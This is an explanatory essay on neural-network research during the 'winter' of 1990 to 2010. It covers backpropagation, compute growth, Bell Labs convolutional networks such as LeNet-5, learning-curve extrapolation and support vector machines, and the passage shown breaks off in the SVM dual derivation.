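# Algorithmic progress in neural networks while computing power was scarce, 1990 to 2010

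## How scarce computing power was, and what "out of favour" meant

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. Most of today's artificial intelligence uses neural networks, but most researchers in machine learning (the study of programs that improve with data) had little interest in them from roughly the mid-1990s until some time between 2006 and 2012. This period is known as the neural-network winter. The researchers who kept working on neural networks trained small models on single workstations, but still produced several methods that later became standard, including convolutional networks for images and the LSTM for sequences. The period offers some evidence on whether methods can keep improving while computing power is scarce.

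### How a network learns

Reading handwritten digits is the textbook example of what a neural network does, and for much of the winter it was also the usual test. MNIST, the common benchmark, consists of 60,000 images of digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 pixels wide and 28 high. A simple network for the task takes in 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and puts out ten, one for each digit. Between them sits at least one "hidden" layer of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed curve f:

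s_j = Σ_i w_ji · x_i  and  x_j = f(s_j)

Here x_i is the output of unit i in the layer below, w_ji is the weight on the connection from i to j, and x_j is the output of unit j. The curve must not be a straight line. If it were, a second layer would add nothing to the first, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

The weights start as small random numbers, so the untrained network's outputs are effectively random. Training needs a measure of how wrong the outputs are, called the error E, and a rule for reducing it. The rule, gradient descent, calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower E, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it.

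w_ji ← w_ji − η · ∂E/∂w_ji

The step size η is the learning rate. All the difficulty is in getting the slopes ∂E/∂w_ji. One could nudge a single weight, run the network again and see what happens to the error, but a network with 600,000 weights would then need 600,000 runs to take one step. Backpropagation delivers every slope at once for roughly the cost of two extra runs. It starts at the output, where the error is known, and works back layer by layer. If g_j stands for the effect of unit j's total s_j on the error, then for a unit i one layer further down

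g_i = f′(s_i) · Σ_j w_ji · g_j  and  ∂E/∂w_ji = g_j · x_i

Backpropagation is the chain rule of school calculus, organized so that no quantity is computed twice. Each step back multiplies the signal by weights and by the slope of the activation function. If those factors are mostly small, the signal shrinks towards zero before it reaches the early layers, which then barely learn. This problem, called the vanishing gradient, occupied researchers for two decades.

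A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation popular and set off a wave of enthusiasm for neural networks, which later fell out of favour. The three were not the first to have the idea, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* notes.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt of Microsoft Research trained a plain network with 800 hidden units on MNIST. Assuming 784 inputs and 10 outputs, it would have 784 × 800 + 800 × 10 = 635,200 weights. A forward run takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward run takes about twice as many, so each image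 requires about 3.8 million operations. They used 50,000 images for training and kept another 10,000 for tuning, and they remarked that hundreds of passes through the data had become practical. Three hundred passes would take about 6 × 10¹³ operations.

At an assumed speed of 100 million operations a second, that run would take between six and seven days. Simard and colleagues put the gain in hardware speed over the previous eight years at 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 32. On a machine that much slower, the same run would take about seven months, too long to run many experiments.

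Experimental compute is all the computing power that researchers spend on trying out ideas, including runs that fail or that nobody reports. It is always larger than the training compute of the model that ends up in the paper, and often much larger. In designing their convolutional network, for example, Simard and colleagues tried 25, 50 and 100 feature detectors in one layer, varied the number of hidden units, compared two definitions of the error, and tested several standard refinements, dropping them when they did not help.

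Algorithmic progress means changes of method that reach the same performance with less computing power or less data, or that reach a performance which was out of reach before. One way to put a number on it is the compute-equivalent gain, which asks how many times more training compute the old method needs to match the new one:

gain at performance p = C_old(p) / C_new(p)

If the old method takes 10¹⁴ operations to reach a 1% error and the new one takes 10¹³, the gain is tenfold. An improvement is called scale-dependent if its gain changes with the size of the training run. Some methods, for example, help little in a small run and a great deal in a large one. The gain is undefined if the old method cannot reach the target error with any amount of computation.

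In practice it is hard to tell progress in methods from progress in hardware, as results for the plain two-layer network show. In experiments from about 1995, a version with 1,000 hidden units misread 1.6% of the MNIST test digits. In 2003 Simard and colleagues got 1.1% with 800 hidden units and the same broad class of distortions added to the training images. They offered two possible explanations for the improvement, faster hardware and a different error function that trained more quickly. Only the second counts as algorithmic progress, but they did not try to separate the two.

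### When neural networks were unfashionable

The best-known evidence for the winter is the opening paragraph of the same 2003 paper, where Simard and colleagues wrote that neural networks had been "extremely popular in the early 1990s" but had "fallen out of favor in research in the last 5 years". They added that in 2000 the organizers of NIPS, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, had pointed out that having "neural networks" in a submission's title correlated negatively with acceptance. Titles mentioning support vector machines (a rival method based on similarities between pairs of examples), Bayesian networks or variational methods correlated positively.

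Simard and colleagues reported the correlation second-hand and without giving a number, so it may have been slight. It could reflect reviewers' prejudice against neural networks, or stronger researchers could already have moved to other subjects and left weaker papers behind. Either explanation suggests that neural networks had lost standing, even at a conference with "neural" in its name.

The conference itself was growing. Paper Copilot, a site that compiles conference statistics, lists 90 papers for the 1987 meeting, and its *NIPS 2003 Venue Overview* gives 198 accepted out of 717 submitted. These third-party counts cover only one conference, but they are consistent with a field that was growing while neural networks, the subject it had grown out of, fell out of favour.

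Sources disagree about when the winter began. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes neural networks as out of fashion "by the 1990s". But the historian Thomas Haigh, who was a student at the University of Manchester at the time, recalls in Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* (2024) that computer scientists of the mid-1990s saw neural networks as new and exciting, and that the subject had just entered Manchester's mainstream second-year courses. The two accounts probably describe different groups. Computer science departments had left neural networks out of their teaching for years, and took them up at about the time specialists were beginning to lose interest. The account by Simard and colleagues deserves the most weight, because they were specialists writing at the time. It dates the turn away from neural networks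 to around 1998, perhaps a few years earlier for those who were quick to leave.

Neural networks remained out of favour into the early 2010s. Understanding AI reports that its writer took an artificial intelligence course at Princeton in autumn 2008 and came away with the impression that neural networks were "a backwater". The winning entries in the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet competitions, which tested the recognition of objects in photographs, used support vector machines. Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, recalled in her memoir, quoted in Understanding AI, that before the 2012 result most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

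The winter conventionally ends with that 2012 victory by AlexNet, a network trained on graphics processors. Specialists in some areas had changed their minds sooner. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) argue in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that the new era started in 2010, partly because speech recognition researchers came round between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet's victory. Others date the end of the winter to 2006, when a new way of training deep networks one layer at a time drew attention. The end date is loose because opinion changed at different times in different subfields.

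### Fashion, funds and the other winter

The evidence that neural networks went out of fashion is much stronger than the evidence that they lost funding. Haigh's account in Communications of the ACM describes grants becoming harder to get, with consequences for graduate students and postdocs, and combined attendance at AI conferences falling from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. But his account covers artificial intelligence as a whole, and most AI in those years did not involve neural networks. Industry kept paying for neural networks where they worked. AT&T's Bell Labs had been developing digit recognition since the mid-1980s, and in 1996 the company NCR built the technology into commercial machines for reading cheques. At one point, according to a book by the journalist Cade Metz quoted in Understanding AI, the technology read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States.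 Simard and his co-authors worked at Microsoft. Small groups in Toronto, Montreal, New York and Lugano also continued their work.

So the winter reduced the number of researchers more than the resources available to them. Some researchers left for other subjects after neural networks did poorly on larger and more complex images, and newcomers had a reason to choose something else. Simard and colleagues thought that research had slowed because outsiders believed training a network took "arcane black magic". A determined researcher could still buy a workstation, which was enough for most experiments of the time.

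The boom and bust in expert systems was a separate event that often gets mixed up with this one. In the 1980s "artificial intelligence" meant chiefly these systems, programs that applied rules engineers had written down after interviewing human specialists. Haigh describes what happened in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). The computer maker DEC boasted that two expert systems saved it more than $40 million a year, and start-ups multiplied. In 1983 the US defence research agency DARPA launched a large programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, on the assumption that existing methods would be ready for use once hardware improved. Customers then found that they had to hire new experts to maintain the software that was supposed to replace experts, and by 1989 DEC itself had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. DARPA gave up its flagship autonomous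 vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its money towards high-performance computing, and the market for expert systems collapsed.

Neural networks had almost no part in that boom. The main AI textbooks of the period dealt entirely with symbols and rules; one, from 1983, dismissed networks that learn from a random start in two sentences. Expert systems were failing in the late 1980s, just as backpropagation was gaining supporters. According to IEEE Spectrum, they failed partly because they ran on specialized hardware that could not compete with cheap desktop computers, which helped people who wanted to train neural networks. The collapse still damaged the name "artificial intelligence", and in the following years neural network researchers tended to call their subject machine learning or pattern recognition.

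Budgets were modest during the neural-network winter, but the computing power a modest budget could buy increased every year. Anyone who treats the winter as a funding drought will therefore draw the wrong conclusions about computing power.

### How fast computing power grew

The standard estimate of that improvement comes from Sevilla and colleagues. They collected 123 notable machine learning systems published between 1952 and 2022, estimated the training compute of each, and fitted straight lines to the logarithms of those estimates. Training compute doubled about every 21.3 months up to 2010 (95% interval 17 to 29) and about every six months after that.

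Twenty years are 240 months. At 20 months each that makes 12 doublings, and 2¹² is 4,096, so the largest training runs should have grown about 4,000-fold between 1990 and 2010. Small differences in the doubling time matter a good deal over such a stretch:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 years | Growth in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 29 months (slow end of the interval) | 8.3 | about 300-fold |
| 20 months (rounded estimate) | 12 | about 4,000-fold |
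| 17 months (fast end of the interval) | 14.1 | about 18,000-fold |
| 6 months (the pace after 2010) | 40 | about a trillion-fold |

The figure of 4,000 is thus accurate to roughly an order of magnitude. It rests on only 19 systems from 1952 to 2010, and the fit assumes that the pace was the same in the 1990s as in the 1960s. As a rough check, Simard and colleagues remarked that hardware had become 1.5 orders of magnitude faster in eight years, which is five doublings in 96 months, or one every 19 months. That rate agrees with the fit. If training runs grew no faster than hardware did, researchers were probably spending about the same amount of money and machine time on a run at the end of the period as at the beginning. After 2010, training runs outgrew the hardware trend, which takes larger budgets, more machines or chips better suited to the job.

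The absolute amounts of computing power were small. The fitted line is at about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations in 2010, and tracing it back to 1990 gives roughly 10¹¹. By 2022, the largest models in the same dataset had reached 8 × 10²³, about four billion times the 2010 level.

This series includes systems that had a learning component, reported experiments, advanced the state of the art and were notable, for example because they had more than 1,000 citations or were historically important. These criteria select with hindsight, and Sevilla and colleagues suspect that a fuller sample of obscure old papers would make the doubling time before 2010 slightly longer. They also recorded only the final training run of each system, because papers seldom report the others. The series would therefore leave out the trials with 25 and 100 feature detectors that Simard and colleagues ran before settling on 50.

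The series therefore measures training compute and leaves out experimental compute, which is what the search for new methods uses. The growth of experimental compute between 1990 and 2010 has to be inferred. Workstations got faster at about the rate of the hardware trend, and more people in machine learning had them every year. The number of people working on neural networks may well have fallen for part of the period, but the decline would have had to be drastic to cancel a doubling every 20 months. It seems safe to say that total experimental compute rose, but not by how much.

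### Slow growth is not a standstill

Computing power in these years was low and grew more slowly than it did later, but it never stopped growing. At a doubling every 20 months, a student who began a doctorate in 1990 could run experiments eight times as large by 1995. An idea that was too expensive to test in one decade became routine in the next on the same budget. The winter therefore shows what researchers managed with scarce but steadily growing computing power, and is only indirect evidence of what happens when the computing power available for experiments stays flat. Drawing conclusions about a true standstill requires working out how much of the progress came from better hardware.

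Scarce computing power raises two questions, which can have different answers for the same method. The first is whether people could find good ideas on small machines, which means thinking of them, testing them well enough to tell that they worked, and publishing them. The second is whether those ideas could beat the alternatives at a size that people could then afford. An idea that passes only the first test may be published twenty years before hardware is fast enough to make it competitive. Other techniques are useful only while computers are slow. In 2003, Simard and colleagues suspected that this was true of some of the specialized techniques that had given neural networks their reputation for being difficult, and that these were adaptations to limits on speed that no longer applied.

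## Convolutional networks at Bell Labs, 1989 to 2003

Researchers of this period both developed the convolutional network and put it to commercial use on the machines they had. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories trained one on handwritten zip codes in 1989, and within ten years a larger version was reading bank cheques. A convolutional network needs far fewer weights than a fully connected one, but the reduction in arithmetic is smaller, which mattered when one training run could occupy a workstation for days.

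### Fewer weights, and somewhat less arithmetic

In a fully connected network, every hidden unit receives every pixel. The network has no information about which pixels are neighbours, so it would learn just as well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) point out in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* that the network also has to learn a separate detector for each position where a stroke can appear. Since a stroke can appear anywhere in the image, the network needs training examples with the stroke in every position.

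A convolutional network has some knowledge of images built in. Each unit in its first layer receives only a small window of the image, often 5 by 5 pixels, which is the unit's local receptive field. The units form square grids called feature maps, and all the units of one map apply the same 25 weights to their windows. This is weight sharing. A feature map amounts to one small detector that slides across the image and records how strongly it responds at each place, an operation mathematicians call convolution:

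x_m(r, c) = f( b + Σ_i Σ_j w_m(i, j) · p(s·r + i, s·c + j) )

Here x_m(r, c) is the output of the unit in row r and column c of map m, p is the brightness of a pixel, and w_m(i, j) is one of the map's 25 weights, with i and j running from 0 to 4. The window moves s pixels from one unit to the next, b is a constant that training also adjusts, and f is the usual fixed curve.

Subsampling lowers the resolution of the maps from layer to layer. Once the network has detected the end of a stroke, the rough position of that end relative to other strokes is useful, but its exact position varies from writer to writer and can be misleading. A subsampling layer averages each block of 2 by 2 units into one. Moving the window two pixels at a time has a similar effect.

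Most parts of the Bell Labs convolutional network had already been published. Local receptive fields go back to the early 1960s. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had described weight sharing, and Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron had alternated feature detectors with subsampling but was not trained with backpropagation. The Bell Labs group combined these parts and trained all the layers together on real images.

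The first layer of their 1989 network shows what each part saves. It had 12 feature maps of 8 by 8 units, 768 units in all, and took in an image of 16 by 16 pixels. Leaving out the constants, the count is:

| First layer with 768 units | Different weights | Multiply-adds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (768 × 256) | 196,608 | 196,608 |
| Local 5 × 5 windows, no sharing (768 × 25) | 19,200 | 19,200 |
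| Local 5 × 5 windows, shared weights (12 × 25) | 300 | 19,200 |

Local windows cut both columns about tenfold. Weight sharing cuts the number of weights another 64-fold but doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because the computer still has to multiply 25 pixels by 25 weights for each of the 768 units. Sharing does save arithmetic when a network scans a whole line of writing, because neighbouring positions overlap and the computer can work out the feature maps once and reuse them.

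The saving in data comes from the backward pass. Backpropagation first computes a slope for every connection as if nothing were shared, then adds up the slopes of all connections that use the same weight. Each image therefore supplies 64 pieces of evidence about how a first-layer weight should change. LeCun and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the gap between the error on new examples and the error on the training set:

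E_test − E_train ≈ k · (h / P)^α

"Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" (1998) gives the gap between test error and training error as approximately k(h/P)^α, where P is the number of training examples, h is a measure of the network's capacity to fit arbitrary data, k is a constant, and α lies between 0.5 and 1. If capacity rose in proportion to the number of weights, a network with a tenth of the weights would need a tenth of the examples for the same gap. That assumption is doubtful, though. Yann LeCun and his colleagues found it "somewhat of a mystery" that fully connected networks with very many weights did as well as they did, and conjectured that training from small initial weights limits the effective capacity at first.

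### The zip-code network of 1989

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) used 9,298 digits from real mail that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, with 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. The network's first layer had 12 maps. The second had 12 smaller maps of 4 by 4 units, and each unit took its input from 5 by 5 windows on eight of the first layer's maps. The third layer had 30 hidden units, each connected to every unit in the second, and the last had ten outputs. Each unit had its own bias. Including these biases, the four layers had 1,068, 2,592, 5,790 and 310 parameters, or 9,760 in total, and more than half belonged to the 30 hidden units in the third layer.

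The training run took 23 passes and three days on a SUN-4/260 workstation. Its training compute follows from three numbers:

- 7,291 images × 23 passes = 167,693 presentations of an image.
- One forward run takes about 64,000 multiply-adds.
- Each of those multiply-adds comes to about six operations once the backward run is included.

64,000 × 167,693 × 6 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰ operations

The result could be off by a factor of two because it leaves out the work of estimating second derivatives during training. It is close to the roughly 10¹¹ operations expected for 1990 from the long-run trend in training compute. Spread over three days, it comes to about 250,000 useful operations a second. In 2022, a laptop repeated the training in about 90 seconds.

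The network misread 5.0% of the test digits but only 0.14% of the training digits. This wide gap suggests that it had nearly memorized its training examples and that more data would have helped.

In the same year, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues presented a second version in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. It showed even more clearly that the amount of arithmetic doesn't depend only on the number of weights. The network had separate averaging layers, 2,578 parameters and 98,442 connections. They derived it from a network with four times as many free parameters using Optimal Brain Damage, which deletes the least important weights. They added 2,549 printed digits to the training set and made 30 passes, which again took three days, this time on a SPARCstation 1. By the same calculation, the run used about 1.7 × 10¹¹ operations, nearly three times as many as the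 first network's, although the second network had only about a quarter as many parameters.

This version misread 3.4% of a test set that included 700 printed digits. All the errors were on handwritten digits, so the error rate on those alone was about 4.6%, compared with the earlier 5.0%. The difference is about ten digits and could be due to chance. No network could have avoided some of the remaining errors. Le Cun and colleagues traced about half of them to faulty separation of neighbouring digits before the image reached the network, and another quarter to wrong labels in the test set.

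Running the network took much less computation than training it. A signal-processing board in a PC classified more than 30 prepared digits a second, and the whole system, including the camera, processed ten to twelve a second.

### Deciding which networks to train

These runs fitted on a workstation partly because the group adjusted the weights after every image instead of once per pass through the data, a method known as stochastic gradient descent. In 23 passes over the zip code digits, this made 167,693 small corrections with about the same amount of arithmetic as the older procedure needed for 23. Each correction was noisier, but real data are repetitive, so a few hundred digits are enough to determine roughly how the weights should change.

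Léon Bottou, who later worked with LeCun on convolutional networks, had seen a change of method make a supercomputer unnecessary in speech recognition. In *Convolutional Networks*, he recalls that an earlier group needed weeks on an Alliant supercomputer to train time-delay networks, which share weights along the time axis of a recording. His own variant, trained by stochastic gradient descent, ran on an ordinary workstation. The comparison doesn't give a precise measure of the speed-up, because he was recognizing words and the earlier group was distinguishing single speech sounds.

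The Bell Labs group could not train every network it designed. By 1993 it had 60,000 digit images and a candidate network that would take three weeks to train on all of them. *Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993) showed why the obvious shortcut, training all candidates on a small part of the data and keeping the best, can pick the wrong network, and it proposed an alternative.

A learning curve plots a network's error against the number of training examples, l. They modelled the curves for new examples and for the training set as

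E_test(l) = a + b / l^α  and  E_train(l) = a − c / l^β

With few examples a network fits its training set almost perfectly and does badly on new digits. As l grows, the two errors approach the same limit, a, which is the best this design can do with unlimited data. The model becomes easy to fit if the two curves approach the limit symmetrically, so that b = c and α = β:

E_test + E_train = 2a  and  E_test − E_train = 2b / l^α

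On a log-log plot, the sum of the two errors is then a flat line and their difference is a straight line with slope −α. The experimenter trains the candidate on several subsets of moderate size, measures both errors, and draws the two lines. These lines give a, b and α, which the experimenter uses to extend the curve to the full dataset. If b and c differ, a weighted sum of the errors still gives a flat line.

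In an invented example of what the training error adds, α = 1, design A has a = 3% and b = 30, and design B has a = 2% and b = 180, with b/l expressed as a fraction.

| Training examples | Test error, A | Test error, B | Training error, A | Training error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.3% | 3.8% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 15,000 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| 60,000 | 3.05% | 2.3% | 2.95% | 1.7% |

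Network A has the lower test error at 10,000 examples, but at 60,000 it makes a third more errors than B. The average of the training and test errors at 10,000 is already 3% for A and 2% for B, so B has the lower limit and needs more data to get near it.

Cortes and colleagues first tried the method on a simple linear classifier that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Measurements on up to 2,560 examples predicted its error on much larger sets very well. The group also checked that a small fully connected network followed the straight lines. The practical test compared the existing Bell Labs network, by then known as LeNet, with a version that had more feature maps. At 12,000 digits it was already clear that the larger network would do better, but not by how much, or whether the improvement justified three weeks of computer time. From three measurements, the group predicted that its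 error at 60,000 digits would be less than half the old network's. They then did the full run, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

If the number of passes stays the same, a run on 12,000 digits takes a fifth as long as a run on 60,000, or about four days instead of three weeks. The method therefore lets a group reject several weak designs in the time one full run takes. The evidence for it is thin on large convolutional networks, which mattered most, because only one of them got both a prediction and a full run. If the extrapolation had wrongly rejected a design, the error would also be hard to notice, because nobody would have spent three weeks training that design in full.

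The theory behind the curves covered simple classifiers with many weights and predicted an α between 0.5 and 1 for them. Real curves can be less regular. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of later work, covers cases in which more data makes performance worse, and its opening figure shows two crossing curves that no single number can describe.

Crossing learning curves are a serious problem for anyone short of computing power. Small trials favour designs that learn quickly from little data, and these often have less capacity. A group that can run only small trials and ranks designs by the results will consistently tend to discard the ones that would do better at larger sizes. Trials at several sizes reduce this bias if the curves show some sign of crossing within the range the group can test, but they don't help when a design's advantage appears only far beyond that range.

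The 1993 method predicts how a network's error will change with more training data while the network's size stays fixed. It does not directly predict the error of a network ten times larger than any the group had trained. But LeCun and colleagues report that they used similar measurements, plotting training and test error against the number of examples, to determine that their networks needed more capacity. This led to LeNet-4 and LeNet-5.

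### LeNet-5 and the cheque readers

LeNet-5 takes in an image of 32 by 32 pixels and passes it through seven layers.

| Layer | Contents | Free parameters | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 6 feature maps, 28 × 28 | 156 | 122,304 |
| S2 | the same 6 maps averaged to 14 × 14 | 12 | 5,880 |
| C3 | 16 feature maps, 10 × 10 | 1,516 | 156,000 |
| S4 | the same 16 maps averaged to 5 × 5 | 32 | 2,000 |
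| C5 | 120 units, each connected to all of S4 | 48,120 | 48,120 |
| F6 | 84 units | 10,164 | 10,164 |
| Output | 10 units with weights set by hand | 0 | 840 |
| Total | | 60,000 | 345,308 |

The convolutional layers C1 and C3 account for about 80% of the connections, and therefore of the arithmetic, but under 3% of the parameters. C5 and F6 contain nearly all the others. Most maps in C3 take input from only some of the maps in S2, which limits the arithmetic and encourages them to learn different features. The 84 units of F6 form a 7 by 12 grid, and each output unit compares the pattern on that grid with a stylized drawing of its digit.

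LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on the 60,000 MNIST digits for 20 passes, which took two to three days on one 200 MHz processor of a Silicon Graphics server. Training involved 1.2 million image presentations and, counted as before, about 2.5 × 10¹² operations, some 40 times as many as the 1989 run. It took about as long as in 1989 because the group had used almost all of the gain in processor speed to train a larger network on more data.

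"Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" (1998) states that in 1989 a network as complex as LeNet-5 "was therefore not even considered", because it would have needed several weeks of training and more data than was available. The training estimate is plausible, since at the speed achieved on a SPARCstation 1, the LeNet-5 run would have taken about six weeks. Runs that long would have made it hard to repeat the experiment with a different number of feature maps, although nothing in the theory of 1989 ruled the network out.

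Test error settled at 0.95% after about ten passes through the training set. The group then retrained the network on subsets of 15,000 and 30,000 digits and found that the error was still falling with more data, so they made 540,000 extra images by randomly shifting, stretching, squeezing and slanting the originals. They kept the training run at 1.2 million presentations, which meant using each image only twice, and the error fell to 0.8%. Apart from making the images, this improvement required no extra computation.

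Because the group ran other networks on the same digits, one can see roughly what size and structure contributed:

| Network | Free parameters | Test error without distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 300 hidden units | about 240,000 | 4.7% |
| Fully connected, hidden layers of 300 and 100 units | about 270,000 | 3.05% |
| LeNet-1 | about 2,600 | 1.7% |
| LeNet-4 | about 17,000 | 1.1% |
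| LeNet-5 | 60,000 | 0.95% |

LeNet-1, designed during the group's zip-code work, beat plain networks with about a hundred times as many parameters. Its lead depended partly on how the group prepared the images. LeCun and colleagues report that when a program straightened the digits first, the plain network with 300 hidden units had an error rate of 1.6%, about the same as LeNet-1. Their best result, 0.7%, came from combining three LeNet-4 networks, the second and third of which were trained mainly on digits that were difficult for the earlier ones.

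LeNet-5 was the network inside NCR's cheque-reading machines. The 1998 paper is inconsistent about the volume: its abstract gives several million cheques a day and its introduction millions a month. *SN* (Bottou and LeCun, 1988) described the group's simulation software, and some NCR cash machines ran compiled SN code on signal-processing boards. Later notes on the software's web page cite estimates that the cheque-reading system once handled 10 to 20% of American cheques, in line with the figure from Metz's book. None of these figures is audited, but they leave little doubt that the network did useful work at scale in the middle of the winter.

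### Distorted digits, 2003

By 2003 the Bell Labs method had accumulated many special techniques, and Simard and colleagues at Microsoft removed most of them. Their convolutional network moved its windows two pixels at a time instead of using averaging layers. It had five feature maps in the first layer and 50 in the second, followed by 100 fully connected units, and it trained without momentum, weight decay or separate learning rates for different layers.

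Simard and colleagues put more effort into the training images, adding elastic distortions that bend each part of the digit differently. The distortions of 1998 had moved the whole digit in one way, for example by slanting it. The new program picks a random horizontal and vertical shift for every pixel, blurs the field of shifts so that neighbouring pixels move together, multiplies it by a chosen strength and redraws the image. The result resembles a digit written with an unsteady hand. With too little blur the image turns to noise, and with too much the whole digit slides sideways.

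| Test error on MNIST | Simple distortions | Elastic distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, 800 hidden units | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Convolutional network | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Simard and colleagues concluded that the size of the training set matters most and convolution next, but the two are hard to rank from these error rates. LeCun's group had put the uncertainty of such rates at about 0.1 percentage points, or ten test digits, so the plain network with elastic distortions is level with the convolutional network without them. Both methods supply the same kind of knowledge, that a bent or shifted 7 is still a 7. Distorted images supply it through examples, which lengthens training, while convolution builds part of it into the network's design. Even so, combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

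### Why few others took it up

Convolutional networks had users outside Bell Labs, and by 1998 LeCun and colleagues could cite work on faces, signatures and speech. But they remained a niche method for more than a decade, despite their commercial success and strong results on a well-known benchmark.

A lack of data helps explain why convolutional networks were slow to spread beyond handwriting. Handwriting was unusual in having large collections of labelled images, because banks and the postal service had a use for them. The increase from a few thousand digits to 60,000 made LeNet-5 worth training, and most other vision problems had no comparable datasets. Digits were also becoming too easy to demonstrate the method's advantage. Support vector machines, which had no built-in knowledge of images, came within a few tenths of a percentage point of LeNet-5 on MNIST. LeCun and colleagues predicted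 that the advantage of neural networks would become "more striking" as datasets grew, but readers in 1998 had to accept this without proof.

Hardware was a real obstacle to recognizing photographs but much less of one to reading documents. The arithmetic in convolutional layers grows with the number of pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many as LeNet-5's input, so training with the same feature maps and the same number of images and passes would take three to five months instead of two to three days. Recognizing thousands of kinds of object would also take many more feature maps. In 2012, AlexNet needed graphics processors to classify photographs. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, a talk to chip designers, LeCun (2019) called the history of neural networks "inextricable from hardware". He was surely right about large images, but the explanation fails for small ones. Anyone with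 a good workstation and a few days could have trained LeNet-5 in 1998, and the trained network needed less computation per digit than the support vector machines it competed with.

Software and fashion may also have limited the use of convolutional networks. LeCun's group wrote its networks in SN, which by 1998 was built on the group's own dialect of Lisp. A company called Neuristique sold some versions of SN until 2001, but an outsider would more likely have had to write the convolutions, the backward pass and the summing of gradients for shared weights from scratch, then find learning rates that worked. As late as 2003, Simard and colleagues thought it worth telling document researchers that a simple "do-it-yourself" implementation was good enough. They also complained of a "confusing plethora" of neural network methods, which must have made it hard for a newcomer to choose one.

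Fashion made all of this worse, because a researcher who expected reviewers to be unenthusiastic about neural networks had little reason to spend months programming one. Its effect is hard to separate from the others, but it was probably not the main cause. Even researchers who ignored fashion, such as the groups at Bell Labs and Microsoft, applied convolutional networks mostly to characters and documents, where they had enough data and the images were small.

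## Kernel methods, the approach that suited small machines and small data

The support vector machine also came out of Bell Labs, where Vladimir Vapnik, Isabelle Guyon, Bernhard Boser and Corinna Cortes developed it in the early 1990s. It came close to LeNet-5 on handwritten digits and displaced neural networks as the favourite of machine learning researchers. Its developers were colleagues of the neural network researchers more than opponents. Cortes, Guyon and Vapnik, for example, wrote a 1994 comparison of digit classifiers with Bottou and LeCun.

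Kernel methods work only with similarities between pairs of examples, which are computed by a fixed function called the kernel. The best-known kernel method is the support vector machine. It trained in minutes on a few thousand examples, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples.

### The widest gap between two classes

Suppose a sheet of paper has two kinds of points on it, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a straight line separates them. The line consists of the points where

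f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0

The function f is positive on one side of the line and negative on the other. The sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is the inner product of w and x, written w·x. The same formula works for an image with 784 pixels, where w has 784 entries and the line becomes a flat surface called a hyperplane.

If one line separates two classes of examples, infinitely many others usually do too. Vapnik had proposed in the 1960s choosing the line farthest from the nearest example. This distance is called the margin. With a wide margin, new examples that differ a little from the old ones are still likely to fall on the correct side of the line.

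The distance from a point x to the line is |f(x)| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ = √(w·w) is the length of w. Multiplying w and b by the same number leaves the line where it is, so one can choose the scale that makes f equal to +1 or −1 at the nearest examples. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and the widest margin belongs to the shortest w:

minimize ½ w·w  subject to  y_i (w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

This problem has no solution if a single mislabelled point sits among the wrong class. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, removed the restriction with the soft margin, which lets each example fall short by an amount ξ_i and charges a price C for it:

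minimize ½ w·w + C Σ_i ξ_i  subject to  y_i (w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

A high penalty on violations gives a narrow margin with few of them, and a low penalty gives a wide margin with more. Penalizing the sum of the shortfalls keeps the problem easy. Penalizing the number of misclassified examples would be more natural, but finding the line with the fewest errors is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always works. In their own experiments, Cortes and Vapnik squared the sum of the shortfalls.

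### From coordinates to similarities

The shortest w is always a weighted sum of the training examples. If w had a part at right angles to all of them, removing that part would shorten w without changing any w·x_i. One can therefore write

w = Σ_i α_i y_i x_i

where the α_i are numbers that are zero or positive. An example well outside the margin gets α_i = 0, because the line would stay the same without it. The remaining examples lie on the margin or violate it, and these are the support vectors.

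The standard way to find the α_i attaches one of them to each condition as a multiplier. For the case without violations this gives

L = ½ w·w − Σ_i α_i [ y_i (w·x_i + b) − 1 ]

The solution is the point where L is lowest with respect to w and b and highest with respect to the α_i. Setting the slope for w to zero gives the weighted sum above, and setting the slope for b to zero gives Σ α_i y_i = 0. Substituting both into L leaves the dual problem:

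maximize Σ_i α_i − ½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j y_i y_j (x_i·x_j)  subject to  α_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i α_i y_i = 0

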